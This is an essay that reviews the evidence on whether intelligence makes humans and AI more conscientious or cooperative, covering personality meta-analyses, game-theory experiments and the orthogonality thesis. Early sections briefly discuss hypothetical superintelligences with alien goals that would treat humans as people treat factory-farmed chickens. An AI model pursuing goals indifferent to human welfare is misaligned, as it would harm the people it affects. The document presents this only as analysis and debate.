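# Does intelligence make minds conscientious or cooperative? The human evidence, and what clever sociopaths can and cannot show about other minds

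## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

Whether intelligence and good conduct go together is an old question in philosophy. Socrates, in Plato's *Protagoras*, argued that virtue is a form of knowledge and that nobody knowingly does wrong. David Hume held that facts about how the world is cannot settle how it ought to be without some added value or goal. Psychologists have since compared people's intelligence test scores with their personalities, criminal records and behaviour in games played for money. The question became more practical when researchers began to discuss superintelligence, a mind far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. If cleverer people behave better on the whole, perhaps a very clever machine would too.

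When someone claims that smarter minds are better minds, a common reply is that there are brilliant sociopaths, people who feel no guilt and care little for others. But the claim has careful defenders. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, writes that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them. The economist Scott Sumner defended a similar position in a Doom Debates podcast, *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025). According to the blog post *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), he thinks rising intelligence makes agents more ethical, and is cautiously optimistic that this pattern will continue beyond the human level.

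Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not expect intelligence to make minds conscientious or cooperative. In *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, a page on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that some people do grow kinder as they learn and reflect, and call this "a contingent fact about us". They imagine a machine whose only goal is to build tiny titanium cubes, and expect it to get better at building cubes as it becomes smarter. Their argument there does not rely on sociopaths. Steven Byrnes does use the word in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, but he bases his forecast on how certain algorithms search for actions that maximise an objective, not on clever human criminals.

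### Four claims in one sentence

"Smarter minds are better minds" can mean at least four things: that intelligence guarantees good conduct; that intelligence and good conduct correlate among humans; that intelligence gives any agent, whatever it wants, a reason to cooperate; and that AI systems, as companies now build them, behave better as they become more capable. People often confuse these claims, although evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

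One clear exception, such as a highly intelligent person who understands that an act is cruel and does it without regret, would refute a guarantee. Defending the guarantee would require an argument that such a mind cannot exist. Such arguments usually rely on the idea that a better reasoner will discover more moral truths, and on moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act wrong necessarily gives one some motive not to do it. Few people in the present dispute defend the guarantee. When Yudkowsky listed the steps of his case and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed at once that AIs are not "automatically nice". Aaronson also accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips.

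Sumner's view may be closer to the guarantee. Bayesian Investor, in *Further thoughts on AI ethics* (2025), takes Sumner's position to imply that psychopaths are incapable of empathy because something is missing from their cognition. If so, the brilliant sociopath would not be a counterexample, because he would not be fully intelligent. That is a respectable hypothesis as long as psychologists can detect what is missing with some test other than the bad behaviour itself. If a lack of concern counts as a lack of intelligence, the guarantee is true by definition and gives no reason to trust a machine that does well on every ordinary test of ability.

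The claim that intelligence and good conduct are correlated in humans concerns averages over many people, so only large samples in which both are measured can support or undermine it. A brilliant sociopath refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees good conduct but does not refute the correlation, just as one smoker who lives to 95 does not show that smoking is harmless. Evidence that clever people steal, cheat or harm others at least as often as everyone else would count against the correlation. Even a solid correlation would not show that intelligence is the cause, since a bright child who behaves well may do so because of good schooling and a safe neighbourhood.

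The claim that intelligence supplies a reason to cooperate covers even agents with no kindness, so it has to be assessed largely by argument. The argument has to show when keeping agreements benefits an agent that cares only about its own ends, for instance when it will meet the same partners again or when they can retaliate. Experiments with money can then show whether clever people notice such gains and take them. A sociopath who keeps his bargains because breaking them would leave him worse off is an instance of this claim, but his reason may lapse once the other party is too weak to matter. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* separates two parts of Sumner's optimism. It gives a chance of over 90% that cooperating entities will dominate the world, but expresses much less confidence that humans will be among those they cooperate with. It compares humans to factory-farmed chickens: people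 mostly know of the ethical concerns, but costs seem to decide what they do.

Researchers can test the claim about present AI systems by comparing models of different ability, but they have to separate the effect of ability from the effect of developers training these products to behave well. Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite evidence that more capable models agree more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety work, such as training on human feedback, and write that a capable model without that work does not show the same alignment. Their own experiments don't test this explanation, so it rests on the literature they cite. If they are right, the trend depends largely on whether developers choose to do safety work.

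### The terms

Intelligence in people means the general ability that IQ tests measure. In machines it means the ability to achieve goals across many kinds of task, and an AI that runs a fraud skilfully is intelligent in this sense. An IQ score compares a person with other people, which is one reason a finding about humans does not automatically apply to machines.

Conscientiousness, the personality trait of being orderly, diligent and self-controlled, is different from conscience, the capacity to feel that an act is wrong and to feel guilt afterwards. An embezzler who keeps meticulous false accounts is conscientious but may have no conscience. Agreeableness, the trait of being compassionate, polite and trusting, is closer to what people mean by good character.

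Cooperation means acting for a joint gain when one could do better, at least in the short term, by exploiting the other party. Kindness means wanting someone else's good for its own sake. Firms in a price cartel, for example, cooperate to overcharge their customers. Psychologists use "prosocial behaviour" for any behaviour that benefits others, whatever its motive, so a prosocial act alone does not show that someone is kind.

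Psychopathy is a set of traits that includes callousness, lack of guilt, manipulation, impulsiveness and antisocial conduct. Psychologists measure it on a scale. "Sociopath" is the everyday word for a person high in these traits, not a clinical diagnosis.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. On the *Orthogonality* page of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with two carpenters, one who learns the craft because he needs a table and a neighbour who enjoys it. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, whose wording Myers and Everett quote, added two provisos to the thesis, that the goal must be of feasible complexity and that it must not refer to the agent's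 own intelligence. The second proviso excludes cases such as an agent whose final goal is to be stupid, which would presumably not stay intelligent.

This is a claim about which minds are possible. It contradicts the guarantee, but it is compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and good conduct, as Myers and Everett point out. It also does not settle how hard it is to give a machine one goal rather than another. Yudkowsky and Soares make that reservation themselves. So does the philosopher Leonard Dung in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, where he concludes only that nobody may assume a superintelligence has good goals merely because it is very intelligent.

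Even if every combination of intelligence and goals is possible, the two may correlate in the machines that people actually build. If they do, knowing how intelligent an AI is provides some information about its goals. Myers and Everett are therefore wrong to write that, given the orthogonality thesis, this knowledge should provide "no diagnostic information" about them. Aaronson distinguishes what is possible from what is likely. He rejects the "practically-relevant version" of orthogonality and proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead, on which intelligence can be separated from decent goals, but normally only with some effort. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a related complaint, that a defender of the thesis argues only against the idea that all human-designed superintelligences would share a small set of goals, which is a stronger claim than a critic needs. Much of the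 disagreement is therefore about likelihood, which the bare thesis does not address.

### How to read a correlation

A correlation, written *r*, is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures move together. Variance is a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, and the square of *r* is the share of variance the two measures have in common. If intelligence and conduct correlate at *r* = 0.2, they share 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%, of their variance. The other 96% of the variance in conduct has no straight-line relation to intelligence.

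We can turn a correlation into a prediction by measuring scores in standard deviations, a unit of distance from the average. One standard deviation on an IQ test is 15 points, so a person with an IQ of 130 is two above the average of 100 and scores higher than about 98% of people. If the correlation between IQ and good conduct is 0.2, that person's expected conduct score is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 66% of people. People with that IQ vary around this expected score almost as much as the whole population varies around its average, with a standard deviation 0.98 times as large (the square root of 1 − 0.04).

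The table applies the same arithmetic to several correlations, assuming that both measures follow a bell curve and are linearly related. The last column covers the worst-behaved 2.3% of people, those at least two standard deviations below average in conduct.

| Correlation | Variance shared | Expected conduct at IQ 130 | Share at IQ 130 who behave worse than average | Share at IQ 130 among the worst-behaved 2.3% |
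|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50th percentile | 50% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 58th percentile | 42% | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 66th percentile | 34% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 73rd percentile | 26% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 84th percentile | 12% | 0.03% |

With a correlation of 0.2, a million people with an IQ of 130 would include about 7,000 whose conduct is that bad, compared with about 23,000 in a million people taken at random. So even if a modest positive correlation holds, we should expect thousands of brilliant scoundrels. A correlation that is nearly useless for judging one person can still make a considerable difference at the extremes of a large population.

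The multiplication is reliable only within the range that researchers have measured. For a mind twenty standard deviations above the human average in intelligence, it would predict conduct four standard deviations better than average. No evidence supports that figure, because nobody has tested such a mind and the IQ scale does not reach that far.

### What people assume about clever machines

Myers and Everett tested whether ordinary people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. They ran nine studies, all pre-registered (they filed their plans in advance), and reported 3,895 participants in total, though the sample sizes they list for the separate studies add up to 3,913. Participants read short descriptions and gave ratings. One study described either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, whom experts had found to be extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality.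 In other studies, participants rated the agent before and after reading that a breakthrough (for Tom, a pill) had drastically raised its intelligence.

Participants expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral, whether it was human or artificial. In the study with fixed descriptions, intelligence level accounted for about 11% of the variation in morality ratings that other factors in the analysis didn't explain. Participants also expected more moral agents to be more intelligent, and this effect was somewhat stronger, at 15%.

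"Moral" here could mean only knowing the rules, which plausibly does require intelligence, so three of the studies asked about moral competence (understanding norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes, explaining a judgement) separately from moral motivation (concern to avoid harm, to help and to be fair). Myers and Everett told participants in these studies to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent has. When the breakthrough made the agent smarter, both ratings rose, competence more than motivation. Rated motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom. In the last study, participants stated directly how much they expected the increase in intelligence to change each quality, and they expected motives to improve by about 0.9 standard deviations for both the man and the machine.

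People also trusted a more intelligent AI more. It seemed more dangerous in some of the studies, less dangerous in others, and not significantly different in the rest. Myers and Everett suggest that people see a smarter AI as more able to do harm but less inclined to, and that these two beliefs have opposite effects on how dangerous it seems. The samples were British, and the evidence is self-report about imaginary agents. By contrast, earlier work by Koverola and colleagues, which Myers and Everett mention, found that people associated superhuman ability from brain technology in humans with immorality.

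The studies are not evidence that the inference is sound, however common it is. OmegaAI does not exist, and the participants had no record of its conduct to judge by. Their ratings measure people's expectations, and a larger sample would only measure those expectations more precisely, since thousands of people can share a mistake. Participants could judge Tom from a lifetime of dealing with other people but had no comparable experience with superintelligent machines, yet in two of the before-and-after studies that compared Tom with OmegaAI, the inference was stronger for OmegaAI. Myers and Everett allow that the inference may be roughly right for the AI products now on sale, because of safety training, but they worry that people who believe smarter AI is safer will see less reason to demand that training.

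## Are more intelligent people more conscientious or more agreeable?

The British participants in Myers and Everett's studies expected a cleverer agent to be a better one. Some early psychologists expected the same of people. Edward Thorndike thought that virtues and social skills would probably rise with cognitive ability, according to *Relationships between Personality and Cognitive Ability*. Psychologists have since tested the idea in hundreds of samples by giving the same people an intelligence test and a personality questionnaire. On average, the correlation between intelligence and either conscientiousness or agreeableness is almost exactly zero.

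### The broad traits

Most of this research uses the Big Five, which describes personality with five broad traits: openness to experience (roughly, curiosity and a liking for new ideas), neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood), extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Each divides into narrower traits. A rival model, HEXACO, adds a sixth broad trait, honesty-humility. It covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed, so it is closer to everyday ideas of moral character than anything in the Big Five.

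Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022) combined the results of 272 studies, covering 162,636 people, in their meta-analysis *Personality and Intelligence*. They accepted only four families of personality questionnaire, so that each trait would mean much the same thing across studies. They also wrote to researchers who had measured intelligence and personality but hadn't reported how the two were related, which makes it less likely that the meta-analysis included only striking results.

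General intelligence correlated at −0.02 with conscientiousness (214 studies), 0.00 with agreeableness (196 studies) and 0.02 with honesty-humility (23 studies, about 32,000 people). Of the broad Big Five traits, only openness (0.17) and neuroticism (−0.08) had a noticeable link with intelligence. On these figures, we would expect someone with an IQ of 130 to be at the 48th percentile for conscientiousness and the 50th for agreeableness. Anglim and colleagues conclude that intelligence is "relatively unrelated to whether someone is a kind and moral person".

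Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Meta-analytic relations between personality and cognitive ability*, used even more data, running 3,543 meta-analyses of 79 personality traits and 97 abilities. Their *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities Relations Database* covers research from 1925 to 2013, which is older on the whole than the research Anglim and colleagues used, more than half of which dates from 2010 or later. They found correlations of 0.01 for conscientiousness and −0.01 for agreeableness. Corbeanu and colleagues (2023), in *Conscientiousness and Cognitive Abilities*, pooled 81 studies and found a correlation of 0.02 between conscientiousness and overall cognitive ability. The correlation was −0.06 for both crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge such as vocabulary, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The three projects probably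 share many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

Some results differ from the overall pattern. Colom and Shih Ma (2024), in *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*, tested 299 Spanish university students and found a correlation of −0.24 between general ability and a factor representing agreeableness, so the more able students tended to be less agreeable. But when Anglim and colleagues looked only at studies that used the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a long, thorough IQ test, agreeableness correlated with intelligence at 0.12. That is the strongest support in their data for the view that intelligent people are more agreeable, though it comes from only about 16 studies and 3,200 people. A correlation of that size would put someone with an IQ of 130 at about the 59th percentile for agreeableness.

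### The narrower traits

A broad trait can have zero correlation with intelligence because two narrower traits within it correlate with intelligence in opposite directions. Conscientiousness includes industriousness (working hard and finishing things) and orderliness (liking neatness and routine). A scientist who works hard at a chaotic desk is industrious but not orderly. Agreeableness includes compassion (caring about other people's feelings) and politeness (following the rules of considerate behaviour).

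Stanek and Ones argue in *Of Anchors & Sails* (2023) that both broad traits hide differences of this kind. They report that general mental ability correlates with compassion at 0.26 and with industriousness at 0.32, after correcting for measurement error, which raises the correlations somewhat. These figures may not hold generally, because they depend heavily on Project Talent, a survey of American high-school students that began in 1960. That survey supplied about 354,500 of the 357,568 people in the compassion analysis, or 99%.

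Two appendices to the book, *Intelligence-Personality Relations* and *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, give the results with and without the survey. The table compares these results with those of Anglim and colleagues. All correlations are uncorrected.

| Trait | Anglim and colleagues | Stanek and Ones, all samples | Stanek and Ones, without Project Talent |
|---|---|---|---|
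| Conscientiousness | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Industriousness | −0.06 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Orderliness | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Agreeableness | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Compassion | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Politeness | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without the Project Talent survey, the link between intelligence and compassion disappears. The figures for the broad traits don't change, because Stanek and Ones used the survey only for some of the narrower traits. This is a large part of why the meta-analyses agree about conscientiousness and agreeableness overall but disagree about the narrower traits within them.

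The method of averaging also matters. Stanek and Ones weighted each study by its number of participants, so one very large survey could outweigh all the other studies combined. Anglim and colleagues used a method that assumes the true correlation varies between settings, which limits the weight any single study gets.

Project Talent was a large, representative survey, so it is good evidence that brighter American teenagers of that time described themselves as more caring and hard-working. It is much weaker evidence about people in general, since the 16 other samples in the compassion analysis show no such pattern. Anglim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.10 between intelligence and compassion with one questionnaire, the Big Five Aspect Scales, but only 0.01 with another. A third questionnaire gave small negative correlations for altruism (−0.07) and tender-mindedness (−0.05).

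Even with Project Talent excluded, the two teams disagree about industriousness, including whether its correlation with intelligence is positive. Stanek and Ones grouped scales from many questionnaires under that heading, and they estimate that the corrected correlation lies between −0.11 and 0.36 in most settings. Scales that measure finishing work may correlate differently with intelligence than scales that measure ambition, so a single average for both deserves little trust.

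Honesty-humility is also almost unrelated to intelligence. Anglim and colleagues found correlations of 0.00 for sincerity, 0.01 for both fairness and modesty, and 0.06 for greed avoidance. Stanek and Ones found a correlation of 0.01 for Machiavellianism, the readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends, so clever people are about as manipulative as anyone else. Their strongest correlation for a trait with some moral content was for tolerance, at 0.18 before correction, which fits the link between intelligence and openness.

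### Do less able people become more orderly?

Tidiness is the part of conscientiousness with the clearest negative correlation with intelligence. Anglim and colleagues found that a liking for order went with slightly lower intelligence across different questionnaires, and that questions about cleaning and tidying had some of the stronger negative correlations of any they examined.

One explanation is the intelligence compensation hypothesis, which holds that organised behaviour in pursuit of long-term goals may make up for limits in intelligence. *Mind-Personality Relations from Childhood to Early Adulthood* takes this view. A student who finds the work hard, for example, needs lists, routines and long hours to get the same marks as a quicker classmate. The habits work, so the student keeps them and over the years becomes more orderly than the classmate, who never needed to acquire them.

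The rival explanation is that selection into the sample produces the correlation, without anyone's personality changing. Suppose 900 people apply to a university, and each has one score for ability and another for diligence, both from 1 to 3. The two scores are unrelated, and each of the nine possible combinations has 100 applicants. The university adds each applicant's scores and admits everyone with a total of at least 4.

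| Ability | Average diligence of all applicants | Diligence needed for admission | Number admitted | Average diligence of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 100 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 200 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | any | 300 | 2 |

Ability and diligence are uncorrelated among the applicants, but among the 600 admitted students the correlation is −0.5. A psychologist who recruited volunteers on campus would find that the cleverer students tend to be less diligent, and might invent a theory to explain it, even though the pattern comes entirely from how the admissions office selected students.

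Real selection is much looser than this, but it can still produce the small correlations in the literature. If ability and diligence are unrelated in the population, each correlates at 0.3 with whatever decides admission, and the top half get in, the correlation between ability and diligence among those admitted is about −0.06 (assuming bell curves). That is the same size as the negative figures Corbeanu and colleagues found. Studies of workers would show a similar effect if employers hire for both ability and diligence.

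It is hard to tell selection and compensation apart with the existing data. Anglim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.03 between intelligence and conscientiousness in samples with an average age under 18, which should be less selected because nearly all children go to school, compared with −0.03 in samples aged 18 to 59. Either selection or compensation, which needs time to work, could explain that difference. Corbeanu and colleagues found no evidence in their data that the type of sample made a difference, which counts somewhat against selection.

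Selection also doesn't easily explain why intelligence correlates more negatively with organisation than with diligence. Universities and employers reward hard work more than tidiness, so selection should make the correlation with diligence the more negative of the two. In the HEXACO data, it is 0.02 for diligence and −0.07 for organisation. If people instead become orderly to compensate for finding new problems hard, order should have its strongest negative correlation with fluid intelligence. Stanek and Ones find a raw correlation of −0.25 between the two across 50 samples, but Anglim and colleagues find −0.02 for a similar trait across 12. A study that followed children for decades and recorded whether the less able ones became more orderly would be a better test.

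### What the questionnaires can miss

These personality figures come mostly from people's descriptions of themselves, which contain errors. Random errors pull a correlation towards zero, but correcting for them changes little here. In Anglim and colleagues' work, the correction raises the correlation between intelligence and openness from 0.17 to 0.20, and a correlation of zero stays at zero.

A more serious worry is that intelligent people know better which answers look good. Anglim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Schilling and colleagues of real and simulated job selection, where people have a motive to look good. Intelligence correlated there at 0.07 with conscientiousness and 0.06 with agreeableness, slightly above the usual figures. Anglim and colleagues did not find the same rise in their own high-stakes samples, where the correlations were 0.01 and −0.02. If faking distorts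 the results, it most likely makes intelligent people look better than they are, so correcting for it would not strengthen the case that intelligence improves character.

Self-descriptions could also err the other way. Someone with exceptionally hard-working colleagues may rate herself as lazy when most people would call her diligent. We cannot tell from questionnaires how common this is. Conviction records and games played for real money are useful partly because they do not depend on what people say about themselves.

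There is also less data on highly intelligent people. Of the 272 studies that Anglim and colleagues collected, 124 had fewer than 200 participants. A random sample of 200 people would include about five with an IQ above 130 and usually nobody above 145. Anglim and colleagues looked for curved relationships, in which intelligence might begin to matter only at high levels, and found minimal evidence of them. This result is reassuring for the ordinary range of intelligence but tells us very little about the most gifted one person in ten thousand. Pooling the studies does not fill this gap, because most of them share it. *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations* also points out that the samples in individual studies can be "decidedly non-random".

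### Are gifted children unusually moral?

Many writers on gifted education believe that very bright children have an unusually strong sense of justice and feel other people's suffering more keenly. The American psychologist Linda Silverman made this case in the 1990s, drawing heavily on descriptions of children seen at her clinic. These descriptions may be accurate, but parents who bring a child to a clinic for the gifted are not typical, and such a clinic sees few average children for comparison. A six-year-old who can explain why a rule is unfair also makes a stronger impression than one who feels the same but can't put it into words.

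In the 1920s, Lewis Terman gave character tests to gifted children in California, including some that gave them a chance to cheat or exaggerate what they knew, and reported that they did better than other children. But his team found many of the children by asking teachers to name their brightest pupils. Teachers may well have overlooked clever children who lied and disrupted the class, so the sample may have been partly chosen for good behaviour.

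Standard personality research gives the popular claim little support. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* reports that only two of the Big Five traits, openness and neuroticism, have been consistently linked to giftedness. Gifted adolescents score about half a standard deviation higher on openness than others. This may partly explain the impression they make, since a curious child who questions conventions is likely to ask about war and fairness, among other subjects. *Personality and intelligence*, a small twin study (not Anglim's similarly titled paper), found that children's IQ correlated at 0.26 with persistence but not significantly with cooperativeness.

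*An Investigation of the Relationship between Personality, Cognitive Ability, and Work Engagement* (Macke, de León and colleagues, 2022) compared 353 Swedish members of Mensa, a society for people with very high IQ scores, with a sample from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. The Mensa members scored 1.4 standard deviations higher in cognitive ability and 0.65 standard deviations higher on honesty-humility, which is a large difference. With the correlation of 0.02 that Anglim and colleagues found, a gap in ability of that size should produce a difference in honesty-humility of only about 0.03 standard deviations. The relationship could be far stronger at the top of the range, but it seems much more likely that the difference comes from the many other ways in which people who join a society differ from people who do piecework online.

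## Do more intelligent people cooperate more when money is at stake?

People may not behave as they describe themselves in questionnaires, so economists pay volunteers to play games in which each player can gain by exploiting another, and record what they do. Groups of more intelligent people cooperate considerably more when the same two players meet repeatedly and cooperation is profitable in the long run. The results are mixed when cooperation costs money and brings nothing back.

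### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. It has four payoffs: T for defecting against a cooperator, R for joint cooperation, P for joint defection and S for cooperating with a defector. They always rank T > R > P > S. The table shows what one player earns in a simple version.

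| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Standard game theory predicts that both will defect if they meet only once and care only about their own money.

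Repetition changes the incentives, because a player can punish tomorrow what the partner did today. Suppose that after every round there is a fixed chance, written δ (delta), of another round with the same partner. Both players threaten permanent defection: each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. A player who keeps cooperating can expect to earn

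R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets T once and P in every round after that, which comes to

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as profitable when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives the condition

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose a player earns 5 for cheating a partner who cooperates (T), 3 when both cooperate (R) and 1 when both cheat (P). Cooperating then earns more than cheating if the chance of another round is above (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If the chance is 0.75, a pair can expect four rounds in all, so a player who keeps cooperating can expect 12, while one who cheats from the start can expect 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other three, for a total of 8. If the chance is 0.25, the cooperator can expect 4 and the cheat about 5.3.

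Neither player needs to be kind for this to work. Cooperation can last under this condition, but it may never start, because two players who always defect are also doing the best they can against each other, however likely another round is. The formula leaves out S because it describes a player whose partner is already cooperating. A player who doesn't know what the partner will do also has to consider the risk of being exploited and getting S.

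### Groups of similar ability

The economists Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos ran the most thorough experiment on intelligence and cooperation, reported in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). A working paper of the same title (2016, revised in 2017) describes the design at length. They gave students at the University of Warwick a Raven test, in which people complete visual patterns of increasing difficulty. Two days later, the higher and lower scorers played in separate sessions, without being told how they had been grouped. When the researchers asked roughly 100 of them about it afterwards, only one or two mentioned intelligence.

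Each session lasted 45 minutes. Students played one repeated game after another, each with a new anonymous partner from the same session, and earned about £20 on average. The payoffs were T = 50, R = 48, P = 25 and S = 12, with a 0.75 chance of another round. The threshold here is (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08, far below 0.75, so selfish players could easily sustain cooperation. A player who cheated a cooperative partner gained 2 units once and stood to lose 23 in every later round.

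The two kinds of group cooperated at similar rates in the first few games, but by the end, students in the high-scoring groups cooperated 80% to 90% of the time and those in the low-scoring groups about 40%. Proto and colleagues also used the students' choices to estimate which strategies they were following in the last five games, and did the same for another set of sessions in which the chance of another round was only 0.5. "Conditional cooperation" in the table covers strategies that begin by cooperating and then respond to the partner, such as grim trigger and tit for tat (copying the partner's last move).

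| | Higher scores, 0.75 | Lower scores, 0.75 | Higher scores, 0.5 | Lower scores, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | 87% | 53% | 40% | 23% |
| Always cooperate | 9% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Always defect | 4% | 44% | 60% | 77% |
| Expected earnings per round | 46.3 | 33.0 | 30.1 | 27.3 |

The more intelligent students decided faster, so they played more games in the 45 minutes and got more practice. Practice explains only part of the gap in cooperation. When Proto and colleagues compared the groups after the same number of rounds, 21% of the more intelligent students and 43% of the others were always defecting.

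Who a student played with also affected cooperation and earnings. In some sessions, the researchers mixed students of all abilities. Over the first twelve games, cooperation was about 14 percentage points lower in the low-scoring groups than in these mixed groups, while the high-scoring groups did not differ significantly from the mixed ones. Students of the same ability earned about 3 units less per round in a low-scoring group than in a mixed one.

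### Why the abler groups kept cooperation going

Proto and colleagues think the main reason is that students with higher scores made fewer errors in carrying out a strategy. Neither grim trigger nor tit for tat calls for defecting when both players have just cooperated, so the researchers counted every such defection as an error. Students with lower scores made more of these errors.

They compare these errors to goal neglect, in which a person can state a rule when asked but fails to apply it. The psychologist John Duncan and his colleagues studied goal neglect by showing people pairs of letters and numbers. Participants had to read out any letter on the right and switch to the left when a minus sign appeared. People with lower scores on intelligence tests more often ignored the sign, though they could repeat the instruction. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player might similarly understand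 that steady cooperation pays and still take the extra 2 units.

Small differences in error rates add up. For example, a pair has an 85% chance of getting through four rounds without a slip if each player slips in 2% of rounds, but only a 61% chance if each slips in 6%. Each slip can set off retaliation, and the player it hurts may expect the next partner to cheat too.

If this explanation is right, ability should matter less in games where nobody gains by breaking an established pattern. Proto and colleagues tested this with three more games, each with a 0.75 chance of another round.

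In the stag hunt, two players who both choose "stag" get 48 each. A player who chooses "hare" gets 25 whatever the partner does, and one who chooses stag alone gets nothing. Once both choose stag, a player who switches immediately earns less. High- and low-scoring groups both quickly started cooperating and continued to do so.

In the battle of the sexes game, two players earn nothing unless they coordinate on one of two outcomes. One outcome pays 48 to the first player and 25 to the second, and the other reverses those amounts, so the fair solution is to take turns. The more intelligent groups alternated more often than the less intelligent ones, by more than 10 percentage points, but both failed to coordinate about equally often and earned similar amounts. Once a pair had begun to alternate, students in both groups rarely broke the pattern.

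The researchers then changed the payoffs of this game so that a compromise gave each player 48, but a player could take 52 and leave the partner with 12. If both tried this, they got 10 each. This restored the temptation to cheat, and the gap between the groups returned, with the more able students reaching the compromise more often.

| Game | Immediate gain from breaking the pattern | Choices that broke it | Did lower scorers break it significantly more often? |
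|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 units | 2.5% | Yes |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | 4 units | 7.4% | Yes |
| Stag hunt | None | 0.8% | No |
| Battle of the sexes | None | 1.9% | Not at the usual 5% level |

The pattern supports the explanation, though "error" is partly an interpretation. A student who took the 2 units may have done so because he was impatient or suspected that his partner was about to cheat, not because he forgot anything. It was still usually a bad way to make money, because a partner who never forgave him would cost him about 69 units over the three more rounds he could expect on average.

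### Were the abler students kinder?

The abler students were clearly not unconditional cooperators, since most of them did not keep cooperating when the chance of another round fell from 0.75 to 0.5. In the low-scoring groups, cooperation began at about 50% and sank to very low levels. In three of the four high-scoring sessions, it fell or stayed roughly flat. It rose in the fourth, which Proto and colleagues treat as an anomaly. With only four sessions, however, one exception is hard to dismiss, and abler groups may be somewhat better at establishing cooperation even in this less favourable game.

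With these payoffs, selfish players can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 0.08, so they could have done so at 0.5 as well. But they would have needed more trust, because a shorter game leaves less time to recover from being exploited in the first round. When the chance of another round is 0.75, grim trigger earns more on average than always defecting if at least 16% of partners are conditional cooperators and the rest always defect. When the chance is 0.5, at least 38% must be conditional cooperators. In the low-scoring groups only 23% were, so always defecting paid more. In the high-scoring groups 40% were, and the two strategies paid about the same.

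Proto and colleagues also asked students whether they had cooperated because "I feel that is the right thing to do" or because "It makes me feel nice". The high- and low-scoring groups did not differ significantly in their answers to either question. After a partner defected, high-scoring students defected in return as often as low-scoring students, or slightly more often.

These results are evidence that intelligence helps people gain from cooperation where there are gains to be had. A wholly selfish player who understood the game would have behaved in much the same way, so the results aren't evidence that intelligent people care more about others.

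Proto and colleagues ran similar sessions with students grouped by personality. Agreeable groups were about 10 percentage points more cooperative in the first round, but most of the difference had disappeared by the end (leaving out one session the researchers considered unusual). Conscientious groups cooperated less than unconscientious ones, by more than 15 percentage points, and earned about 4 units less per round. The researchers traced this to cautiousness, one of the narrower traits within conscientiousness. Always defecting protects a cautious player from being exploited. The conscientiousness result is less certain than the one for intelligence, because one session was much less cooperative than the rest and conscientiousness had no significant effect in the mixed groups. Still, agreeableness, the trait closest to good character, had little lasting effect on cooperation, whereas intelligence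 had a large one.

### Evidence from other repeated games

Economists had noticed a link between ability and cooperation before this experiment. Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, gathered prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. He compared the cooperation rate in each with the school's average score on the SAT, a college admission test. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100-point increase in the average score.

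Jones compared schools rather than individual students, so his result does not show that the cleverest students at any one school cooperated most. Universities with high SAT scores also tend to have richer students, and perhaps students who are more likely to know and trust one another. But the comparison covers more than forty years of experiments by many researchers, so the result is unlikely to depend on one laboratory's methods.

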